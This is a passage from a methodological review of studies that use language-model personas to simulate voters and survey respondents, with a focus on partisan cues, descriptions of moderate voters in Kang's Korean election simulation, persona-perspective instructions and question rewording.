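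The cause may be how models store political information. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by American politicians to find a single direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to partisanship and affects the text it writes. If a party name shifts the model's activity along such a direction, it could change a simulated voter's opinions, tone and dislikes together, even when a researcher wants to change only the vote. Nobody appears to have tested whether party names have this effect in simulated voters.

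### Removing partisan statements in layers

The most detailed test of partisan wording in personas is Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. They built personas from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey and cumulatively removed three layers of text:

- lists of the people and groups the voter loves or hates;
- party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat";
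- past vote, such as "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020".

The love and hate lists came from "feeling thermometer" questions, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Groups rated 90 or more went on the love list, and groups rated 10 or less went on the hate list. Even after all three removals, each persona kept its ideology, most important issues, demographics and interests.

Each simulated person first answered a questionnaire alone. With the full persona, the thermometer gap (the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other party) was 15 points larger than in the real survey. Removing the lists reduced the gap to the survey value, and the later removals reduced it further.

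Removing the lists did not change the results on the other two measures. With the full persona, agents attributed virtually every good trait, such as honesty, to their own party and every bad one to the other. They also strongly preferred to follow members of their own party on social media. Both gaps began to fall only when party identity was removed too.

Michailidis and colleagues conclude that each layer affects the answers that correspond to it. The thermometer result supports this well, but the case for party identity is a little weaker because they removed it after they had removed the lists. The lists often name the parties and their leaders, so the lists alone might have kept the trait gap high if party identity had been removed first.

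The personas then entered a simulated version of Twitter, with 500 agents and 5,000 steps per run. At each step an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news story or do nothing. After a repost, it decided whether to follow the author. Michailidis and colleagues measured segregation with the E-I index:

E-I = (ties between parties − ties within parties) / all ties.

A value of −1 means that nobody follows anyone from the other party, and the full personas came close to that. As a benchmark, the paper uses a study by Gopal and colleagues, which found that 21.5 percent of ties among real American legislators on Twitter crossed party lines, giving an index of 0.215 − 0.785 = −0.57. Removing the lists and party identity moved Republican agents close to this benchmark. Democratic agents came close only after their past vote was removed too, by which point the thermometer gap was already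 too small.

No version of the persona matched all the benchmarks. The benchmarks are imperfect because they describe legislators and people who follow politicians, groups that may be more partisan than ordinary users. But that makes the full persona's result look worse, since its agents were more segregated than even these groups.

Agents saw short public biographies of one another. Deleting partisan statements from these biographies alone had little effect on segregation, so most of it came from each agent's own instructions. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" to the personas did not weaken the influence of politics either. Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the personas make politics too salient. A survey records a person's position on every question, whether or not the person cares about it, and the persona turns each answer into an instruction that is always active.

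The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, but GPT-5.4-mini and models from Google and Mistral gave consistent results. The paper ends with a checklist for researchers who use personas:

- publish the exact persona text and the rules that turn survey answers into sentences;
- report an agent's own persona separately from what other agents see;
- state which attributes should act as instructions for behaviour;
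- remove components both singly and cumulatively, with statistical tests across repeated runs;
- present the same information in different forms;
- compare the results with several real-world findings and report any mismatches;
- repeat the experiment on several models and report the size of the effect as well as its direction;
- vary whatever the conclusion is about.

A party cue that works in one layout may not work in another, which is a reason to try different forms. Michailidis and colleagues cite work by Ye and colleagues in which writing personas as prose instead of bullet points changed cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points.

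### Correct votes from exaggerated partisans

A vote reveals little about the strength of a preference. Someone who mildly prefers the Democrats and someone who despises Republicans may cast the same ballot. A cue that makes mild supporters hostile to the other party can therefore improve the accuracy of a simulated election while making the simulated people less realistic.

Exaggerated loyalty can distort even vote totals. Suppose parties A and B each have the support of 40 percent of the electorate, and 4 percent of A's supporters and 10 percent of B's vote for the other party. Party A then gets 38.4 + 4 = 42.4 percent of the electorate from these two groups. If every simulated partisan votes for the party named in the cue, A gets 40 percent. The cues create a small lean against A by erasing a real difference in loyalty. An error of 2.4 points is small compared with the leans that cues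 can remove, but it could change the winner of a close race.

The drawback is larger when researchers ask about attitudes. In Michailidis and colleagues' questionnaire, agents with full personas were equally hostile on both sides. After all three removals, 46.0 percent of Democratic agents but only 22.4 percent of Republican agents were willing to follow someone from the other party. This imbalance did not show in the full personas because the partisan statements pushed both groups to the extreme. A researcher who checked only for differences between the parties would have preferred the full persona, even though its results were further from the real rates. The paper takes those rates, 33 and 20 percent, from Halberstam and Knight's study of Twitter users.

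Partisan personas can also react unrealistically to new information. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, based personas on 526 American voters who had answered questions before and after a real deliberation event with balanced briefings. The real voters' hostility to the other party fell by 0.21 points on an 11-point scale, while the GPT-5.1 personas' hostility rose by 0.50. Hostility fell five to seven times as much as it should have with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, and barely changed with DeepSeek V3.

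The party label can't fully explain GPT-5.1's reversal. Hostility rose by 0.37 points among its Democratic personas and 0.41 among its Republican ones, but by 0.69 among its independents, who had no party to defend. The questions referred only to "those people", which may have been unclear when the persona had no obvious opponents. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. That is more than three times the change that a balanced political briefing and deliberation produced in real people.

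## Describing moderate voters as balanced

Moderates make up almost half of Kang's simulated electorate and get no party cue, so their debiasing depends largely on the description of them as balanced. Most of that description is about the voter, but one part nearly states the result.

### What the description tells the model

Kang adds a roughly equal chance of voting either way to the moderate's lack of a party, past votes for both sides and focus on candidate quality. The other three are facts about a person that a survey could check, but the equal chance is a statement about the vote, which the simulation is supposed to estimate.

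Kang's example prompt leaves out the fourth element. The closest rule is to compare both sides evenly, which a model could follow by weighing the candidates fairly and then choosing the better one. That doesn't determine how moderates split as a group, because they could all weigh the candidates fairly and prefer the same one, making the split 100 to 0.

Something like this may have happened in Kang's runs. The moderates all judge by the same criteria, so if a model rates one candidate higher on those criteria, most moderates will choose that candidate. An agent with no reason to prefer either candidate may take the first name on the list. Either effect would help explain why the moderate-to-progressive rate varied so widely under the same description, but Kang didn't test for them.

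The three facts are also assumptions, because Kang gives every moderate the same party preference and voting history. Even 18-year-old moderates, who have had little chance to vote, are apparently described as having voted for both sides.

Korean polls suggest that each statement is true of only some moderates. In a poll before the 2022 presidential election, reported in Asia Economy's *37% of Voters Say "I am Centrist"*, 21.6 percent of centrists chose the conservative People Power Party and 20.0 percent chose the Democratic Party, so about four in ten had a party preference.

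Voting for both sides also seems less common than the description implies. According to Daum's *Defection of Yoon voters fueled DP victory*, one in ten people who voted for the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol in 2022 switched to the Democratic Party in 2024, while that party largely kept its own voters. Yoon won about half the vote, so these defectors were roughly 5 percent of 2022 voters. Even if they were all moderates, they would make up about a tenth of a moderate group as large as Kang's. More people will have switched over several elections, but probably not every moderate will have.

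The evidence on candidate quality is mixed. Experts in the Asia Economy article thought centrists paid more attention to individuals than to parties, which supports Kang's wording. But when Gallup Korea asked 1,002 voters the main reason for their choice the day after the 2022 election, Yoon's voters most often cited a change of government (39 percent). People who voted for his progressive opponent, Lee Jae-myung, most often cited dislike of the other candidate, as Na reported in *Reasons for Voting Yoon Seok-yeol*. These figures cover all voters, and moderates may differ.

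### Why an even split predicts a tie

When the labelled partisans all vote for their own side, the progressive candidate's share is 0.26 + 0.48m, where m is now written as a fraction.

| Moderates voting progressive (m) | Source of the figure | Progressive share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Kang's initial configuration | 72.6% |
| 0.82 | Bare prompt, average | 65.4% |
| 0.59 | Full prompt, average | 54.3% |
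| 0.50 | Even split | 50.0% |

If a prompt succeeds in setting m to 0.50, the result is a tie regardless of events, even if the conservative candidate has just gone to prison or the economy has collapsed under a progressive government. The simulation no longer predicts anything about moderates, and because the partisans' votes are also fixed, it can't predict the election either.

This failure is easy to miss in a country with close elections, where a tie is often a decent forecast. The next table excludes votes for smaller parties and compares the real progressive share of the remaining vote with the share produced by Kang's main model, Qwen3, under the full prompt. The last column gives the value of m, in percent, at which the formula would match the real share.

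| Election | Real progressive share | Qwen3's progressive share | m that fits the real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 54.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| 2022 | 49.6 | 47.6 | 49 |
| 2024 | 52.9 | 48.5 | 56 |
| 2025 | 54.5 | 61.3 | 59 |

A forecast of 50 percent would have been closer than Qwen3 in all four elections, missing by an average of 3.1 points compared with Qwen3's 4.5. Qwen3 did better than that forecast only in 2017, when smaller candidates took more than a third of the vote and the formula doesn't apply. Its most accurate simulation was of the 2022 election, but that election was almost a tie, so the result doesn't show whether the model represented moderates accurately or just split them evenly between the candidates.

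### Which split to aim for

Kang expects genuine swing voters to split evenly and regards the full prompt's average of 59 percent as a sign of remaining bias. But 59 percent also fits the real results of 2020 and 2025. The larger problem with the full prompt is that individual runs fall far from the right figure. For 2025, the two models' rates were 74 and 32 percent.

Polls also suggest that moderates don't always divide evenly. About 60 percent of them backed Lee Jae-myung a week before the 2025 election, according to Financial News' *Lee Jae-myung surpasses 50% in bilateral match* (2025). The Asia Economy poll before the 2022 election found 30.9 percent of centrists for Lee, 24.3 percent for Yoon and 9.3 percent for the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo. Yet they slightly preferred the conservative party and wanted a change of government by 36.9 to 32.3 percent. Their lean depended on whether the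 question was about the candidate, the party or the government.

Both polls were taken before the vote, and some centrists will have changed their minds. The exit polls that Kang uses as a check break voters down by age and sex but not by ideology, so they don't show how moderates finally voted.

The split also changes from one election to the next. Blue Roof Politics' *Why Did Democrats Lose the Presidential Election?* describes a study that followed people who supported the Democratic Party in 2020. By the 2022 election, 14 percent of them had switched to other parties, and another 15 percent didn't vote. The defectors were mostly moderates and people in their twenties and thirties, and Ahn's decision to join forces with Yoon influenced many of them. A simulation with a fixed split could not have reproduced this movement, and predicting such movement is a large part of an election forecast's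 purpose.

Replacing 50 percent with a figure from a poll would not solve the problem. If 60 percent of moderates vote for Lee, the formula gives 0.26 + 0.48 × 0.60 = 54.8 percent, close to the real 54.5. But that forecast requires only the poll and simple arithmetic, and the language model adds nothing to it. A figure for how moderates vote is useful for checking a simulation after it has run, but it should not be in the prompt.

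An even split among moderates can be correct nationally but wrong for almost every individual. In progressive Jeolla, in the southwest, Kang's simulated electorate is 36 percent progressive, 50 percent moderate and 14 percent conservative. Splitting the moderates evenly gives the progressive 61 percent. The progressive's actual share in South Jeolla, one of the region's provinces, was 86 percent in 2022, which would require every moderate to vote progressive. In conservative Gyeongsang, the simulated electorate is 34 percent conservative and 44 percent moderate. Matching the 72 percent conservative vote in North Gyeongsang would require 86 percent of moderates to vote conservative. Moderates in the two regions could offset each other in the national total even if few of them were undecided.

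### Who counts as a moderate

The right value of m depends on who counts as a moderate, so a researcher who changes that definition has to change the target too. If Kang had kept the Korean General Social Survey's roughly equal thirds instead of adopting Gallup Korea's pooled figure, the progressive share would be 0.33 + 0.33m, and the value of m that fits the 2025 result would rise from 59 to 65 percent.

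People in the middle also have little in common. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and that mainly people who follow politics closely have consistent ideologies. Someone can be moderate on average while holding a firmly left-wing view of taxes and a firmly right-wing view of crime. Others have centrist views on everything, and some call themselves moderate because they have never thought much about politics. Kang's description fits an attentive centrist far better than it fits the other two kinds of moderate.

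A Korean study of the 2025 election, *균열의 재구성* ("Reconfiguring cleavages"), found something similar when it measured voters on two scales, one for the economy and security and one for social and cultural issues. Supporters of the two main parties overlapped considerably in the middle of the first scale. Voters for Lee Jun-seok, who ran for a new party and won 8.3 percent, also clustered there but were clearly conservative on the second scale. A single "moderate" label would group them with voters who have no strong social views.

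### Having the model infer an ideology first

One alternative to prescribing balance is to have the model decide where each voter stands before it votes. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, compared three versions of a prompt for American voters:

- the first gave the voter's demographics and asked for a vote;
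- the second added the parties' policies and the candidates' backgrounds;
- the third used two steps, in which the model first placed the voter on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and then voted with that position as part of the persona.

They ran all three on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, for 11 competitive states in 2024. With demographics alone, the average error in the Republican share was −21.4 points, with negative values meaning a lean to the Democrats. Adding policies and backgrounds increased the error to −26.0, while the two-step version reduced it to −3.0. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the errors were −20.0, −10.2 and −5.4, in the same order.

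This is a large improvement that needs no instruction to be balanced, and the result can still change with the candidates. It isn't reliable across models, though. With DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, the two-step version still leaned 14.6 points towards the Democrats. The lean of the simpler prompts also depended on the sample. When Yu and colleagues used profiles of real respondents to a 2016 survey, the prompt with only demographics gave the Republicans 63.3 percent of the two-party vote, and the two-step version gave them 46.8 percent. The true figure was 47.7 percent.

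The drawback is that the inferred ideology then determines the vote almost completely. Yu and colleagues measured this with logistic regression, in which each step towards the conservative end of the ideology scale multiplies the odds of a Republican vote by e^β. This multiplier was about 4.6 for real voters (β = 1.53) and about 141 for GPT-4o's 2024 voters (β = 4.95).

If a voter at the exact midpoint is equally likely to choose either party, a real voter one step to the right has about an 82 percent chance of voting Republican, and a simulated one has more than 99 percent. So although the two-step method gets the totals roughly right, hardly any of its simulated voters outside the exact centre are persuadable. The method also exaggerates group differences. Among men in 2020, Republicans led by 2 points in reality and by 47.6 in the simulation.

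### Having the model write the voter

It is tempting to replace Kang's uniform moderate with thousands of different ones and have a language model write their biographies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, found that this can create a lean of its own. They produced about a million American personas with six open models, at four levels of detail:

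- census facts only, with no text from a model;
- added facts such as income and occupation, which the model chose from fixed lists;
- added subjective traits, such as political affiliation and leisure interests, in the model's own words;
- a free description of the whole person.

Simulated votes moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona's description. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote full descriptions and then voted as those people, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. Personas built from census facts alone came closest to the real result. Li and colleagues found the same shift for 2016 and 2020, and in choices that didn't involve parties. Personas with more generated text more often preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap ordinary one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

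Part of the drift may arise because the model also chooses the voter's politics at the third level. If it makes too many people Democrats, they will vote that way. The descriptions were also skewed in tone. As they got longer, they became more cheerful, often using words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioning hardship. A voter with no grievances is probably less likely to support a candidate who campaigns on them.

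Li and colleagues also tried several prompts that told the voting model to be neutral and avoid stereotypes, but none made a substantial difference. A request for impartiality evidently doesn't remove a lean that is already in the persona. The lean isn't always in the same direction, and one Chinese model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election. Kang's fixed sentences at least avoid this problem, because a researcher can read all of them in a minute.

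### Giving voters stable differences

An evenly split group could be 50 people who always vote progressive and 50 who always vote conservative, or 100 people who each toss a coin. If a researcher asks again ten days later, nobody in the first group changes sides, but about half of the second group does. Bang and colleagues found that real people are much closer to the first group. When American respondents answered the same policy questions about ten days apart, only 8.1 percent of their answers crossed the midpoint of the scale.

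Simulated respondents start out with the opposite fault, following the party line too closely. With ordinary personas, opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in human samples. One remedy that Bang and colleagues tested resembles Kang's description. They told the model that real people often hold mixed views that don't follow a single party line. The correlations fell, but mainly because the answers became more random. With this instruction, the Qwen model's repeated answers were only 44 percent as consistent as those of humans.

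Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona random but lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, the importance it placed on six values such as tradition and security, and opinions on particular issues that differed from its party's. Following Converse, they made personas with little interest in politics differ from their party most often. One example is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate change but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

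Bang and colleagues also adjusted the answers statistically to make them more consistent and to match real survey totals for each party. On Qwen, 7.4 percent of the resulting answers changed sides between two askings, close to the human figure. Among methods with about the same consistency, their personas reproduced the real correlations best in all six combinations of survey and open model. Replacing the political traits with hobbies and daily routines made the correlations less accurate, so the gain didn't come from longer prompts alone.

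These results don't show that such personas reduce a political lean, because the adjustment forces the totals to match the survey whatever the personas answer, and the study simulated opinions rather than votes. The results were also weaker on GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest model tested, where the simple instruction about mixed views did better on one of the two comparisons. The traits are useful because they allow a moderate to be an individual with some firm opinions, without dictating how moderates as a group will vote.

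Real accounts of people's lives are better still, if a researcher can afford them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which has since been updated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each adult had completed a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer and a series of surveys. The researchers checked the simulations against answers they had withheld from the model.

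Simulations given only demographics matched 60.4 percent of a person's answers to the General Social Survey, hardly better than the 59.3 percent from giving everyone the most common answer. Simulations given both interviews and surveys matched 72.8 percent. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5 percent of the time. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.57 with demographics alone, 0.38 with interviews and surveys, and 0.26 in reality. Using interviews and surveys removed about 60 percent of the excess correlation, which matters most for people whose views don't fit one side.

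There was almost no lean to remove. On 92 questions related to ideology, the demographic simulations were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal and the fuller ones 0.01 too conservative. Park and colleagues tested attitudes, so a lean could still appear when the same model chooses a candidate. But their result suggests a recent model can have very little overall lean and still misrepresent individuals.

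The participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total, whereas a run of Kang's simulation costs 25 cents. A shorter interview might be enough, since accuracy with interviews alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript. Replacing the interview with a brief paragraph that participants wrote about themselves lowered accuracy to 59.7 percent.

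## Telling the model to reason as the voter

A detailed persona is useful only if the model answers as that person. A model given the description of a conservative farmer might still choose the candidate it would choose by default. The persona-perspective instruction is meant to prevent this. Kang uses it to ask the model for a real Korean voter's judgement, not an AI's.

No published study appears to have tested this sentence on its own. Kang added it together with the other three parts. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) told the model to respond as the person would in real life, "not as an AI", but used that wording in every simulation, so there was nothing to compare it with. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) instead began its prompt by telling the model that it is an AI assistant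 whose task is to answer as if it were the person described.

The evidence for the sentence is therefore indirect. It concerns why simulated voters go wrong and what happens when researchers change the point of view in other ways.

### Two explanations of the error

One explanation is replacement, in which the model's default opinions take the place of the persona's. The other is a wrong picture, in which the model does answer as the persona but is mistaken about what such people think. A simple formula covers both:

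simulated support = (1 − w) × q + w × d.

Here q is the level of support the model would attribute to a group if it answered only from its representation of that group, d is the level of support in its default answers, and w is the weight of those default answers.

In the earlier gun-permit example, 20 percent of conservatives support the permit, but 40 percent of the simulated ones do. Under replacement, the model's picture of conservatives could be exactly right (q = 20) while a quarter of the weight (w = 0.25) goes to a default that always supports permits (d = 100), which gives 15 + 25 = 40. Under a wrong picture, w is zero and q is 40. The persona-perspective instruction can reduce w, which would fix the first case, but it wouldn't help in the second because it contains no facts about conservatives.

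The two explanations predict different patterns of error. Replacement pulls every group towards the model's default, so the error is largest for the groups furthest from it. With the same weight of a quarter, simulated support among liberals would be 85 percent if their real support were 80. Answers would also vary too little between personas, and a change of viewpoint would help even if it added no information. A wrong picture can produce errors in any direction, including simulated conservatives who are more conservative than real ones. Only better information, such as a voter's party or views on particular issues, would probably help.

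Both problems can occur together and hide each other. Suppose 20 percent of conservatives support a policy, but the model's picture of them is a caricature with 10 percent support. If the model's default is 60 percent and gets a fifth of the weight, simulated support is 8 + 12 = 20 percent, which matches the real figure. An instruction that removed the default completely would lower simulated support to 10 percent and make the simulation worse.

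### Evidence for replacement and for a wrong picture

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found a pattern that looks like replacement. They simulated how 100 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, would answer 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. As one step, they asked three models to write opinions that someone with a given sex, education or religion might hold. On half of the questions, the models wrote opinions on the same side whatever the demographic details. For every group, for example, they wrote opinions in favour of allowing governments to film people in public places.

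In another case, a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education had agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. His simulated counterpart strongly disagreed, reasoning that he valued education equally for both "despite past societal norms". Yu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training on human ratings, which rewards widely accepted values. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test models without this training. A model that wrongly predicted that almost everyone held the same view would also produce these results.

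*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* compared simulated politicians with the models' default votes. Without a persona, the two larger models supported all but four of 47 proposals, which put them closest to the centre-left and liberal groups. With personas, the models predicted the votes of the centre-left, liberal and green groups best and those of the far left and the right worst. Replacement would produce this pattern, but a general tendency to vote in favour would explain it more simply. About 77 percent of all real votes were in favour, and a model with that tendency will do well on any group that shares it.

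The study's prompts described each proposal through speeches from the parliamentary debate. In a second test, the researchers replaced these with speeches that argued the opposite side. Simulated politicians from the far left and the right switched their votes much more often than those from the centre, whose votes barely changed. Personas seem to have influenced the model least when they were furthest from its default. Some of the switching may be realistic, though, because opposition parties' votes may depend more on a proposal's details.

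A model's wrong picture of the people it simulates better explains one result in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026). They gave three models the profiles of 340 Americans, including party, and had them predict each person's view of vaccine safety. In reality, 70 percent agreed that vaccines are safe and 4 percent disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 percent would disagree. Gemini 3 Flash was almost right on average, but all three models hardly ever predicted the neutral answer, which a quarter of people gave.

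A chat assistant's default view is presumably that vaccines are safe. GPT erred in that direction, so replacement could explain its error. Claude erred in the opposite direction, and its error was concentrated among Republicans, whose answers it missed by an average of 1.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.60 for Democrats. Claude seems to exaggerate how sceptical Republicans are, and telling it to think harder as a Republican could easily make this worse.

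### Rewording questions to reduce socially desirable answers

The closest controlled evidence comes from a study of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) asked 5,441 simulated respondents ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey, on subjects such as refugees, gun regulation and health insurance. They simulated the full set of respondents on each of three models, all now old: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini.

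They compared the original questions with four changes:

- rewording, which asked what "this respondent" would think instead of "what do you think", and on four questions also used less loaded language or made other edits;
- reverse-coding, which asked six of the questions in the opposite direction, such as whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather;
- an analytical instruction to value logic, evidence and consistency over emotion;
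- a sincerity preamble, which promised that nobody would judge the answers and asked for honest thoughts and feelings.

To measure the effect, they labelled the most socially desirable answer to each question and calculated a signed desirability gap:

D = (S_simulated − S_human) / Z.

For questions with unordered answers, S is the share choosing the desirable answer and Z is 1. If 80 percent of simulated respondents and 60 percent of real ones want more spending on health insurance, D is +0.20. For questions with a scale, S is the average position and Z is the length of the scale, so averages of 4.0 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 give D = 0.6 / 4 = +0.15. A positive D means the simulation favours the desirable answer too much.

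The gap can shrink while the rest of the distribution gets worse, so they also used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two sets of answer shares, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no answers in common. Under their joint criterion, a change reduces the bias only if the gap was initially positive and both the gap and the divergence fall. Rewording a question about racial diversity met this criterion, reducing GPT-4.1-mini's gap from 0.429 to 0.271 and its divergence by 0.073. Rewording one about income inequality did not, because it narrowed the gap by 0.043 but increased the divergence by 0.047.

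These results matter for political lean because, on all nine questions with a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one. This overlap also means the study cannot fully separate a bias toward desirable answers from a political bias. The table shows the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign, and how much each change increased or reduced it. An asterisk means that the 95 percent interval across questions excludes zero.

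| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the original questions | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Full rewording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third-person framing only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Reverse-coding (six questions) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Analytical instruction | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Sincerity preamble | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

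Rewording helped two of the three models. Third-person framing alone gave the most reliable gains, removing about a fifth of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. It also clearly reduced the smaller Llama's divergence. The extra wording edits improved results on some questions and worsened them on others.

Appeals to analysis or sincerity did not systematically help, and both made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that asking for sincerity may draw attention to being judged. The preamble also asks for "your genuine thoughts and feelings", which a model could take as a request for its own opinions. If so, replacement would predict this kind of failure.

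The failure of rewording on Llama-3.1-70B is more consistent with the model having wrong information about the people it simulates. With the original question on gay marriage, its simulated respondents were already less supportive than real Americans. Rewording pushed them further towards opposition and widened the gap by 0.187. Chapala and colleagues point out that reducing the bias can make a simulation less accurate when the model's knowledge of a group is wrong. They also acknowledge that their prompts cannot distinguish social pressure from missing knowledge or stereotypes.

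The gains carried over only partly to other tests. On GPT-4.1-mini, rewording met the joint criterion on the same four of eight questions in both the 2020 and 2024 surveys. It met the criterion in all three countries tested (the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain) on only two of ten World Values Survey questions.

Changing the point of view also had less effect than supplying information. Full rewording reduced GPT-4.1-mini's average divergence by 0.019, while removing ideology and party from the profiles raised it by 0.096, about five times as much.

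### Answering as the voter or about the voter

Third-person framing is hard to reconcile with an instruction to think as the voter. With third-person framing, the model predicts someone else's answer, whereas Kang's prompt has it take that person's place. Chapala and colleagues give three possible reasons why third-person framing helps. The model may be less likely to treat the question as a test of itself, it may have less reason to agree with the user, or it may switch from playing a role to predicting how people answer. The third-person wording could have all three effects, so their experiment can't show which matters.

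A stronger instruction to become the voter could be counterproductive if the benefit comes from prediction. If the benefit comes instead from separating the answer from the assistant's own opinion, "not as an AI" might achieve it within a role. Kang's prompt is a mixture, since it first tells the model that its job is to simulate a voter and then asks it to think like one.

Asking the model to predict each person's vote in an election can also turn a group's mild preference into a unanimous one. If every voter with a given profile has a 60 percent chance of voting progressive, the best single guess for each of them is "progressive", so the model would predict that they all vote that way. Asking for probabilities instead avoids this.

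Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared three ways of introducing a persona on five open models:

- direct, as in "You are a Hispanic woman";
- third person, as in "Think of a Hispanic woman";
- interview, in which the prompt contains an interviewer's question about the person's gender or race and the person's answer, and the model continues as the interviewee.

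On 100 survey questions, the interview format did slightly better than the other two. When the prompt stated race and gender explicitly, the most accurate model's average distance from real people's answers was 0.12 with the interview format and 0.14 with the others. Random answers averaged 0.25. All three formats averaged 0.14 when the prompt used names such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of explicit descriptions.

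The interview format also reduced stereotyping when the models wrote descriptions of themselves as the persona. Third-person prompts barely differed from direct instructions on either task. This is compatible with the findings of Chapala and colleagues, who changed the question, while Lutz and colleagues changed how the persona was introduced. The most successful format was written in the first person, so a third-person prompt isn't automatically better. An interview gives the model an example of the person speaking, which may work better than an order to be that person. The personas contained only race and gender, so the result may not carry over to voters with stated politics.

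Lutz and colleagues also had to discard some self-descriptions because the model had dropped the persona and replied as an AI assistant. This is the most literal form of the problem that "not as an AI" addresses, and the instruction could well help here. Such lapses are easy to see in open text, but they are hard to detect when a simulated voter has to reply with a candidate's name, because the reply looks like any other vote.

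An apparent effect of viewpoint can come from layout. Huang and Lee compared a casual prompt that addressed the model as "you" with a formal survey record. The formal version tended to match individuals' answers better, but a follow-up test linked the gain mainly to presenting the profile as a list rather than to the formal tone.

### Writing freely before choosing

Another way to strengthen a persona is to let the model write as that person before it commits to an answer. The European Parliament study ran its simulation both ways. It scored the predictions with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against missed votes for each type of vote. Always predicting the majority vote would have scored 0.666. With short profiles of each politician, the scores were:

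| Model | Vote only | Reasoning, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.772 | 0.793 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.687 | 0.728 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.688 | 0.670 |

Three of the four models improved with reasoning. Qwen-7B's score fell, but reasoning still made it easier to steer away from its tendency to vote in favour. With longer profiles based on Wikipedia, it voted in favour 95.1 percent of the time without reasoning and 83.7 percent with it, and the number of abstentions it predicted correctly rose from 19 to 199.

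Yu, Zhou and colleagues found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning in their survey simulations. This may be because the survey respondents had only demographic details, while the simulated politicians had a named party and speeches to respond to. Reasoning can connect a politician's party to an argument in a debate, but it can't supply a political history that the profile leaves out. A model's written reasons are also not a reliable record of why it chose its answer, so a reason in the voter's voice doesn't prove that the persona determined the vote.

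Kang's full prompt also has the model give a reason before naming a candidate, so some of its improvement over the bare prompt may have come from giving the reason first rather than from the sentence about the AI's viewpoint.

### When the persona adds nothing

Telling a model to adopt a viewpoint can't do much if the profile contains little information about that viewpoint. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without a persona on the same 31 World Values Survey questions. The persona prompts instructed the model to take the viewpoint of a real American respondent and listed up to eight details about that person, such as age, education, income and religion.

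The persona lowered the share of exact matches from 37.0 to 36.6 percent with Llama-2-13B and raised it from 39.1 to 39.8 percent with Qwen3-4B. Neither difference was statistically significant, and random guessing would have scored 27.3 percent. Results hardly changed on most questions but changed a lot on a few, and the largest shifts tended to be in small demographic groups.

Both models are small, one dates from 2023, and the profiles omitted party and ideology, so the study is a weak test of political personas. It does show, however, that asking for a person's viewpoint is not enough. The models may have ignored the profiles, or they may have used them but gained little useful information. Comparing accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

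More capable models and richer profiles don't remove the limit. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of 100 answers instead of one question at a time. They measured how far real people were from their nearest simulated counterpart, on a scale where 1 means as close as another sample of real people. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 across prompts that varied the wording of the instruction and the persona. A simple statistical model fitted to the human answers scored 1.04 on one survey and 1.09 on the other, though the comparison was unfair because it had seen the data it was tested on. More reasoning, longer answer histories and stronger models such as GPT-5.4 did not close the gap.

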